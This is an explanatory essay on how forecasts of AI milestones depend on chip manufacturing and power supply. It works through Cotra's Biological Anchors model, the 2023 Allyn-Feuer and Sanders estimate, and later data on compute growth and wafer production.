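# How forecasts of AI milestones depend on hardware and manufacturing constraints

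## What it means for an AI forecast to depend on hardware

A forecast about artificial intelligence gives a date or a probability for a milestone, such as a program that can do a software engineer's whole job. Many of these forecasts depend on a second forecast of how many specialised chips the world will make and how much electric power there will be to run them. Hardware appeals to forecasters because it is easier to measure than progress in AI, which has no agreed unit. Anyone can count factories and power stations, and these take so long to build that today's orders already determine much of the supply for the next few years. It is harder to predict the milestone from the supply of chips.

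### Compute and where it comes from

The computing power used for AI is called "compute" and is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Developers use training compute to produce a model. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers use experimental compute to test ideas for better training methods, mostly before committing to a large run. A finished model uses inference compute each time it answers a question or works on a task, and recent models use more of it because they reason at length before answering.

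The final training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that such runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% of that spending at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest went to experiments, unreleased models and the production of artificial training data. Final runs may account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the money spent, because experiments leave chips idle more often. These figures exclude inference, on which OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion in 2024, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

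Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations, so forecasters use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁶ in 2024 terms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute in the largest models grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, so effective compute grows roughly ten- to thirtyfold. If training compute stayed constant, effective compute would still grow two- to sixfold a year, provided that algorithms kept improving without more chips for experiments, which is disputed. Growth in training compute also comes only partly from using more chips. An Epoch AI analysis cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of that growth to larger numbers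 of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs.

AI chips come out of a long chain of factories. The chain starts with the EUV (extreme ultraviolet) tool, a lithography machine that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The tool prints the finest patterns on a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes dozens of large chips at once. The company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it. A step called advanced packaging joins the two into one working AI chip; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The chip then goes into a data centre, where it draws around 1,000 watts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and that chips without power sit in warehouses. In late 2025 the slowest step was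 perhaps HBM. Each step also has its own lead time, the time between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it.

AI chips differ in performance, so forecasters usually count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match their performance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

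### The basic identity

Write M for the milestone happening by some fixed date, and H for a state of the hardware supply at that date. List the possible states so that exactly one of them will come true. Then

P(M) = Σ P(M given H) × P(H), summed over all the hardware outcomes H.

To calculate the probability of a milestone, a forecaster multiplies its probability in each possible state of the hardware by the probability of that state, then adds the results. This is a standard rule of probability and holds for any milestone and any hardware variable, so forecasters can go wrong only in the probabilities they put in.

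Suppose chips in 2030 will be either ample or scarce, with a 60% chance that they are ample. Suppose also that the milestone is 50% likely if chips are ample and 20% likely if they are scarce. The overall probability of the milestone is then (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, or 38%.

A forecast should include the chance that the milestone arrives even if chips run short. A forecaster who assumes the milestone requires ample chips will multiply the 0.6 chance of ample chips by the 0.5 chance of the milestone given ample chips and get 30%, when the full sum is 38%. The error grows as a shortage becomes more likely. If ample chips are only 20% likely and the conditional probabilities stay the same, the full sum gives 26% and the shortcut gives 10%. Chaining several such steps together can make the error larger.

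The toy case also shows how much news about chips should change a forecast. Learning that chips will be scarce lowers M from 38% to 20%, which is still well above zero. Raising the chance of ample chips by ten points raises M by only three, because the two branches are 30 points apart. If the branches did not differ, chip supply would have no bearing on the milestone, however tight it got. Most of the argument in a hardware-based forecast is therefore about the size of that gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, recommends building forecasts around conditional questions for a related reason: a decision-maker given only a figure of 20% learns very little about what would change it.

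### Three links between chips and a milestone

How much a forecast differs between plentiful and scarce chips depends on what the milestone needs chips for. If the milestone requires a minimum amount of compute, its probability is zero when chips are too scarce to provide that amount. If chips only affect the speed of progress, a laboratory with fewer chips reaches the same milestone later. If chips limit only deployment, the model exists either way, but there are too few chips to run it for everyone who has a use for it.

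When chip supply affects how quickly a milestone is reached, its effect on the probability depends on the deadline. For example, a milestone might take four years of work with ample chips and eight with scarce ones. If work starts in 2026, the milestone arrives in 2030 or 2034. Scarcity then prevents it from happening by 2032, just as if ample chips were a strict prerequisite, but makes no difference to whether it happens by 2040. Two forecasters can therefore agree entirely about what chips do and still disagree about whether they "matter", because they have different years in mind.

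**A model that solves a hard mathematics problem once.** In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 by working with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Other recent results have taken little money or compute. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the price of the text the company's model generated to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. OpenAI later released 722 manuscripts at once, and the average result had taken about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares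 summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Neither figure includes the cost of training the model. Still, at these figures, no plausible chip shortage would have stopped the search for a proof. Hardware matters more for training, because a model that can find such proofs presumably needs some minimum amount of training compute, which makes chips a strict prerequisite. Developers have already reached that minimum for problems of this difficulty, so P(H) is 1 and forecasts of future chip supply don't affect the calculation. A harder problem might have a higher minimum.

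**A fully automated programmer** is a system that can do everything a human software engineer does, without human help. One such system is enough to meet the milestone, even if it isn't widely deployed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were completing 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. Automating the whole job will probably require better training methods, and the compute available for experiments limits how many of them a laboratory can try in a month, and at what scale.

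A chip shortage mostly slows AI progress rather than stopping it, because companies can keep researching and training new models on a fixed amount of compute, as Epoch AI points out. A single laboratory can also keep growing for a while during a general shortage by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves room for one of them to do this.

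Compute is also only one input to AI research. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This is an opinion, not a measure of output, but it suggests that better tools can make up for some missing chips. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's measures of agent use, so ample chips do not guarantee the fast branch.

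**AI doing a tenth of the world's work.** This milestone requires enough chips to train a capable model and then to run it almost everywhere. About 3.5 billion people have jobs, so a tenth of the world's work is roughly what 350 million people do. If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 did all of it, each would have to do the work of 17 or 18 people, leaving none for training, experiments or the recommendation systems that occupy many of these chips today. Whether a chip could do that much depends on the task and the model, and FLOP are a poor guide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running agents, measured by an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

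A hardware shortage could delay this milestone for years after a capable model exists, but so could many other things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from the start of large effects on society. They note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. Bengio and colleagues write that medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and the training of doctors. Some work also requires robots. Even with unlimited chips, P(M given H) for this milestone may therefore be well short of 1 for quite some time.

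### From two distributions to a date

Forecasts that produce dates replace the crude categories "ample" and "scarce" with quantities. A requirement distribution is a forecaster's set of probabilities for how much compute the milestone needs. A supply distribution is a set of probabilities for how much compute will exist, or how much one developer could afford, by a given date. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on compute forecasting, divides a 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra into these two parts. The first part estimates the compute that the final training run of a "transformative" AI would need. The second estimates the compute available in year Y by multiplying the operations a dollar buys, the dollars somebody will spend, and the progress of algorithms.

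To overlay the two, assume that the milestone arrives as soon as supply reaches the requirement. For a supply of any given size, P(M given H) is then just the probability that the requirement is no larger than that. Here is a case with invented numbers, in effective compute:

| Effective compute | Chance that this is enough | Chance that this is the supply in 2030 | Chance that this is the supply in 2035 |
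|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 80% | 0% | 50% |

The identity gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 35% for 2030 and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% for 2035. The probability passes 50% about midway between those years, so the forecaster's median date is 2032 or 2033. If new factories open late, and the supply in 2035 is 10²⁷ FLOP with 20% probability and 10²⁹ FLOP with 80%, the probability for 2035 falls to 44% and the median moves beyond 2035, even though the forecaster's beliefs about what the milestone needs have not changed.

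Such a forecast rests on the strong assumption that a milestone requires a certain amount of compute and nothing else. This allows no time for experiments and leaves out any ideas or data that a bigger computer cannot supply. The assumption also fits some milestones better than others. One large training run may be a fair approximation of what it takes to create a capable model, but for AI to do a tenth of the world's work, the requirement has to be expressed as inference compute needed every year.

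The supply distribution is also better known than the requirements distribution. Using company accounts and sales records, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, and engineers can estimate how many more chips factories could make by 2030. No such records exist for requirements. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* recounts that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected that proof in the 2040s as of July, and still expected it in about 2035 just before it was announced. Chip supply probably doesn't explain a miss of that size, since the stock of chips was roughly public knowledge all along; the forecasters had badly overestimated how much the problem would take.

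## The Biological Anchors model of affordable computing power

Most later forecasts that derive a date from compute follow the pattern of Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and warned that many of its numbers could still change. The model is named for the facts about brains, genomes and evolution that Cotra used to estimate how much compute an advanced AI needs.

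The milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined it more exactly as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster than it does now, doubling about every two and a half years. She estimated when a developer could first afford to train a single AI model capable of causing this growth, but did not model the growth itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) suggests reading the result as a soft upper bound on the date, because training such a model is a brute-force route and somebody may find a cheaper one first.

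### Six comparisons with biology

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much computation went into making a brain, which depends on which processes are counted as part of making it.

One option is to count the computation a human brain performs during childhood. The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only slightly more than OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3, which was not transformative. Engineers also seldom match nature's efficiency, so Cotra raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. At the other extreme, she counted the computation performed by all animals since the first neurons evolved. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reconstructs this estimate by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ operations per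 second for each animal (about what a nematode worm manages), which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more comparisons start from an artificial network that does as much computing as a brain. Allowing for some inefficiency, Cotra estimated that this network would perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second and have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹ parameters. Based on measured relations between a network's size and the data it needs, training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the "horizon" in seconds. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for running a company. Cotra didn't know which horizon a transformative model would need, so she used three ranges. The middle range runs from a thousand to a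 million seconds and centres on about 30,000 seconds (eight hours), which gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

In the sixth comparison, the AI has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but a long horizon. Cotra then weighted all six comparisons by how plausible she found them and assigned a 10% probability to all of them being far too low.

| Comparison | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
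| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Each comparison is a wide distribution around its median. According to Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), the combined distribution of requirements assigns meaningful probability to values from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

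### What a developer could afford

Cotra stated the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. For the supply side she forecast three trends: prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling about a millionfold. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She based the growth rate on company finances. The biggest technology firms held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and could borrow several times that, so she guessed that one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a project by 2040, including about $100 billion on compute for the final training run. She also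 assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years, with a limit on the total reduction that depends on the biological comparison used.

The calculation for 2040 goes as follows. Twenty years contain eight halvings of the price, so a dollar buys 256 times as much as in 2020, or 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If algorithms improve tenfold a decade, which is within Cotra's range, they contribute a factor of 100. Then

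$100 billion × 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar × 100 ≈ 2.6 × 10³² FLOP, in 2020 terms.

The next step is to find how much of the requirement distribution lies below that figure. Cotra's curves have their own shapes, but for a rough check it is enough to treat each comparison as a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on its median, with an invented standard deviation of two orders. The supply in 2040 then covers 99% of the lifetime curve, 58% of the short-horizon curve, 38% of the genome curve, 15% of the medium-horizon curve, 1% of the long-horizon curve and practically none of the evolution curve. With the weights in the table,

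(0.05 × 0.99) + (0.20 × 0.58) + (0.10 × 0.38) + (0.30 × 0.15) + (0.15 × 0.01) ≈ 0.25.

The probability that transformative AI is affordable by 2040 is therefore about 25%. This rough estimate is consistent with Cotra's full model, which gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were somewhat too high for early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

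In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had overestimated the price of compute. Hadshar documents the correction in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra had used the public rental price of an ageing chip and assumed that two-thirds of its capacity would be wasted. Newer chips, bulk discounts and better utilisation together made compute nearly ten times cheaper than she had thought. In the rough version above, ten times more compute raises the figure for 2040 from 25% to 35%. A bigger reason for the revision was that an AI able to automate most AI research now seemed sufficient to her, because it could quickly produce the rest.

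Other forecasters have kept the model's structure but changed its components. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, in which investment responds to AI progress, moved the median ten years earlier. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates the computing requirement from scaling laws instead of biology and gives a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. A reviewer of Cotra's draft argues that everyone's timeline should be a variation on her model, because someone who thinks data are the bottleneck can move the requirement distribution upwards. Someone who expects a chip shortage can likewise lower the supply curve, though the model provides no way to estimate by how much.

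### Money in place of factories

The calculation leaves out manufacturing and assumes that a developer with $100 billion can buy as many chips as the price allows. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at half its peak speed it would complete about 4 × 10²¹ in a hundred days. A run of 2.56 × 10³⁰ FLOP (the 2040 figure without the algorithmic gain) would occupy about 600 million H100s for that long, or thirty times all the H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Given how fast sales have been doubling, the industry may well produce that much computing power by 2040, but companies would first have to build the chip plants and power stations.

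Affordability is a defensible proxy for supply. Shortages raise chip prices, so a correct price forecast would already reflect them. But Cotra's price trend comes from years when AI developers bought a small share of the world's chips, and a buyer with $100 billion changes the price. Money also cannot shorten lead times by much.

Cotra acknowledged that she had put little work into this part of the model. Industry specialists regularly publish detailed forecasts of chip costs, but Hadshar quotes her as saying she had "neither read any of this literature nor interviewed any hardware experts". She did list possible sources of improvement, which *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down into a factor of 3 from better transistors, a factor of 6 from designing chips for AI, and three separate doublings as a maturing industry spreads its research costs and produces at larger scale. Multiplied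 together, these give a factor of 144 over about twenty years. The assumed trend requires a factor of 256, so part of it depends on improvements that nobody had identified, such as a switch to computing with light.

Barnett thought the trend too optimistic. Prices had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and he gave about 80% odds that hardware would miss the model's milestones. At his slower rate, a dollar in 2040 buys about a fifth as much computing power, and the rough estimate for that year drops from 25% to 19%. Over fifty years, the gap in what a dollar buys grows to roughly fiftyfold. He also objected that Cotra had entered each trend as a single number, so her uncertainty about hardware did not widen the final distribution.

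Readers replied that AI developers don't buy average computing hardware, and that specialised chips, lower-precision arithmetic and faster connections between chips could keep the price of AI compute falling faster than the general trend, at least for a decade. They also pointed out that widening the distribution makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones.

A commenter on Barnett's post who works in the chip industry raised the most physical objection. The cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18, which opened in 2020, cost $17 billion, and if both trends continued, a single factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080. Computing prices must therefore start falling more slowly well before then, unless cheaper chips stop depending on more expensive factories. Another reader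 answered that each factory also produces far more than its predecessor, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady, and that companies could build smaller plants if they lacked the money for larger ones. The commenter doubted that they could do so cheaply, because even a small plant needs complete EUV tools. ASML sold 42 of these in 2021 at about €150 million each, and one with a weaker laser would not produce the light needed to make chips.

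This argument is strongest for the second half of the century, where Cotra's model needs decades of further price cuts to reach the higher anchors. It is weaker for 2030 or 2040, though the chip industry's history is a milder reason for caution about those dates. For decades, chipmakers have used better computers to design better chips, and their industry has grown faster than the world economy, but its growth never became explosive. Their equipment is also too specialised to convert quickly to making a new kind of hardware.

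How much these inputs move the date depends on what else changes. Astral Codex Ten assumed that the price of compute would halve every 3.5 years, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth and made several other changes, including faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Hadshar found a much larger shift, to about 2090, using forecasts from a 2022 tournament of people with good forecasting records. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. Most of that shift came from spending. Developers' spending is thus at least as important in the model as chip prices, and it is harder to predict from engineering trends.

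In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting rough limits on the date. A fivefold error in the price of chips is tolerable for that purpose.

### The trends by 2026

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's hardware assumptions with Epoch AI's data and finds that her forecasts of both spending growth and falling prices were close to what happened. The tournament forecasters did worse, although they made their predictions two years later. They expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had already spent more than that on a single run by 2023.

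The comparison also depends on levels, not just growth rates. Cotra's original inputs for 2025 were a budget of $1 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which multiply to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest real runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then, so that total was about right. But at the price she adopted in 2022, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $100 million. If that price is right, she had overestimated the budget and underestimated how much computation a dollar buys, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

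Cotra's largest error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was closer to 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the model predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Cotra had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model and relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Barnett's complaint about single numbers was justified here, because a range wide enough to include 200% would have given early dates much more weight.

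Commentators still disagree about whether the requirement distribution was also wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that estimating the requirement was the hard part of the problem. Astral Codex Ten answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

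Recent models give some support to the critics. With algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, and another year of growth raises that to roughly 3 × 10²⁹. The short-horizon median is still several hundred times higher, and the medium-horizon median about 100,000 times higher. Yet by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Task length is not the same as training horizon, and the economy is not doubling every two and a half years. Even so, models can evidently do long stretches of skilled work on far less compute than the comparisons with the brain suggested.

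## The 2023 estimate that made chip and power production one of ten steps

Cotra's model estimates when a developer could pay for enough chips and assumes that somebody could make them. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) instead estimate a 46% chance that the world builds enough chip factories and power stations in time. They multiplied this by nine other probabilities and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had earlier advised chipmakers. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges had started from probabilities of about 10% to 45%.

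The contest rules defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that companies must be using such AI on a large scale by 2043. They set "human cost" at $25 an hour, which has to cover running the AI, a share of its training and a robot body where the job needs one. The ceiling was generous, since about 90% of workers earned less.

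Driverless vehicles could replace every driver, and an AI as intelligent as any human could write bestsellers and advise governments, but neither would meet this test if most other work stayed too expensive to automate. The milestone is therefore much more like AI doing a tenth of the world's work than like the first fully automated programmer.

### The ten probabilities

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps in the list have succeeded.

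| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.06% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
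| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the ten steps multiply to 0.3996%, so the arithmetic is right, but other forecasters disagree about whether multiplying this many probabilities biases the answer low. The war step mostly reflects the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

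If the chip and power step were certain, the total probability would rise only to 0.87%. The cost step lowers the estimate the most, to about a sixth of what it would otherwise be.

The estimate also depends heavily on the deadline. The same method gives 41% for 2100. The chip and power step rises from 46% to 99%, because 77 years is ample time to build factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say 46% is well above the odds they would give such a build-out on its own, because investors would fund factories much faster in a world that already had cheap AGI.

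### What an hour of AGI would cost

To estimate the running cost, the pair started, like Cotra, from the human brain. Cotra had counted roughly one operation each time a synapse fires, or about 10¹⁵ per second. The pair multiplied this by about 1,000 because a real neuron is more complicated than an artificial one, and by another 100 to include the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Their range is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second.

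"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" assumes that a large customer could rent an H100, which delivers perhaps 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, for $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million H100s and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Getting the cost below $25 an hour requires an improvement of about five orders of magnitude.

They did not expect better chips to provide most of the reduction in the cost of running AGI. They thought computation was 98% likely to become at least ten times cheaper, 48% likely to become a hundred times cheaper, and 8% likely to become a thousand times cheaper. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AGI needing much less computation than a brain. They had little idea how much it would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from 10¹⁶ operations per second or fewer up to 10²⁵ or more.

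An AGI at the lowest level becomes cheap enough once chips improve tenfold. At 10¹⁷ the chips must improve a hundredfold, and so on upwards. Each level has a 10% probability, so the chance of success is

(0.10 × 0.98) + (0.10 × 0.48) + (0.10 × 0.08) + (0.10 × 0.02) ≈ 0.16.

Nearly two-thirds of this comes from the lowest level. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the probability that an AGI can run on a hundred-thousandth of the computation the paper attributes to a brain.

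### From working hours to wafers and power stations

To estimate how many AI workers would be needed, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that AI does 10% of the world's work. They counted five billion human workers, more than the 3.5 billion or so in other estimates, who work about 10 trillion hours a year in total. A tenth of that is a trillion hours, which would require about 250 million AI workers if each is busy half the time.

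These workers run on an imagined future chip, the X100, which does 100 times as much computing as an H100 for the same money and electricity. It performs about 10¹⁷ useful operations per second and draws about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. About 50 fit on a wafer. If each AI worker needs 10¹⁶ operations per second, then

250 million × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 25 million chips,

which takes 500,000 wafers and 50 gigawatts, or 50 large power stations. The paper's own entries are 300,000 wafers and 30 gigawatts, a small difference on a scale where each level is ten times the last. If each worker needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, all these figures are a hundred times higher.

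The estimate of the additional chips needed for training spans a much wider range. The pair assumed one full training run for every billion hours of AI work, or about 1,000 runs a year, each taking 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP. Those runs would require between 20,000 and a billion wafers of X100s.

They then laid out seven levels of need and gave each a one-in-seven probability. They assumed that a chip lasts five years, so factories must produce a fifth of the required stock each year.

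| Wafers needed | Wafers per year | Odds of making them | Gigawatts needed | Odds of supplying them | Odds of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 20,000 | 99% | Under 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 99% | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 90% | 10 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 50% | 100 | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 10% | 1,000 | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 5% | 10,000 | 5% | Under 1% |
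| Over 1 billion | Over 200 million | 2% | Over 10,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The average probability is 51% for wafers, 57% for power and 46% for both. The pair expected the needs for wafers and power to rise and fall together, so they multiplied the two probabilities within each row and then averaged the results. Multiplying the averages would have given only 29%, which would be correct if the two needs were independent.

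The odds in each row are guesses informed by industrial facts. In 2022 the world made about 2 million wafers a year on its most advanced production lines, so making 2 million a year for AGI alone would take the equivalent of all that capacity. An EUV tool processes about 160 wafers an hour, but each wafer goes through about 20 times, so one tool finishes around 60,000 wafers a year. Making 20 million wafers a year therefore takes over 300 tools, or about six years of ASML's shipments at the 2022 rate of 55 a year. Making 200 million takes over 3,000 tools.

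They noted that the United States generates about 500 gigawatts of power on average, and that a nuclear plant takes about a decade to plan, approve and build. They were more hopeful about solar, because new installations were adding the equivalent of 30 gigawatts of continuous output each year. If annual additions kept growing by 20% a year, the yearly figure would pass 1,000 gigawatts by 2043. They worried more about supplying enough power in one region, since a training run might need 10 to 100 gigawatts there, and about money, since 100 gigawatts of power stations could cost a trillion dollars.

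### A conflict between the price and the table

The largest rows in the table are inconsistent with the $25 price that the forecast has already assumed. One training run at the top of the range costs $700 billion on X100s, or $700 an hour for training alone if spread over a billion hours of work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this in their discussion of cost by spreading such a run over tens of billions of hours, but they do not do so in the wafer calculation.

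The price limits how many chips AGI can use. A trillion hours at $25 comes to $25 trillion a year. If all of that were spent on X100s at $2.50 an hour, it would pay for about 1.1 billion chips running around the clock, made from about 23 million wafers. If AGI needed 100 million wafers or more, it would cost more than $25 an hour, and the forecast would already have failed at the cost step.

With those three rows removed, the average for chips and power rises from 46% to 79%. The two rows with the fewest wafers are doubtful too, because even the less demanding of the paper's two cases for running AGI needs 300,000 wafers. Keeping only the rows for 1 million and 10 million wafers gives 60%. Using the paper's odds for each row, a fairer figure for this step is therefore between 60% and 79%, which would put the whole forecast at 0.5% to 0.7%.

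### How production has grown since

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put Nvidia's output in early 2023 at roughly 20,000 wafers a year. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers supplied in 2025. That is about 400,000 wafers, twenty times the earlier Nvidia figure and twice the 200,000 a year needed for the 1-million-wafer row. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected it to take 15 years of growth at 17% a year to reach 200,000.

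The two figures measure somewhat different things. The 2023 figure is based on Nvidia's revenue and the price of its A100 chip, the H100's predecessor, so it leaves out other companies' chips, such as Google's. Epoch AI counts chips from four companies, includes those that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, and leaves out the older production lines that made the A100. Some of the twentyfold increase therefore comes from the change in definition.

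The industry has reached the wafer count in that row of the 2023 table but is still far from the computing power. Every wafer in the table carries X100s, hypothetical chips 100 times better than an H100, and no chip made in 2025 was anywhere near that good.

The higher starting point makes the larger rows look easier. Here is the yearly growth each one needs to reach its target by 2038, which leaves five years to accumulate chips before the deadline:

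| Target, wafers per year | Growth needed from 20,000 in 2023 | Growth needed from 400,000 in 2025 | Odds given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 17% | Already passed | 90% |
| 2 million | 36% | 13% | 50% |
| 20 million | 58% | 35% | 10% |
| 200 million | 85% | 61% | 5% |

Chip output has grown far faster than expected, so the 20-million target now needs about the growth rate that the 2-million target needed in 2023. If the same growth rate deserves the same odds, each target gets the odds previously given to the next smaller one. The average for wafers then rises from 51% to about 65%. The odds for power have not changed, so the average for wafers and power together rises only to 52%, and the final estimate rises from 0.40% to about 0.46%.

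Most of the growth so far has come from taking wafers from other products. AI chips used about 1% of advanced wafers at the start and 12% in 2025, while the total supply grew only about 1.7-fold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders foresaw this, writing that Nvidia's production could in theory grow a hundredfold at the expense of phones and laptops. But from 12%, the share of wafers used for AI chips can grow only about another eightfold.

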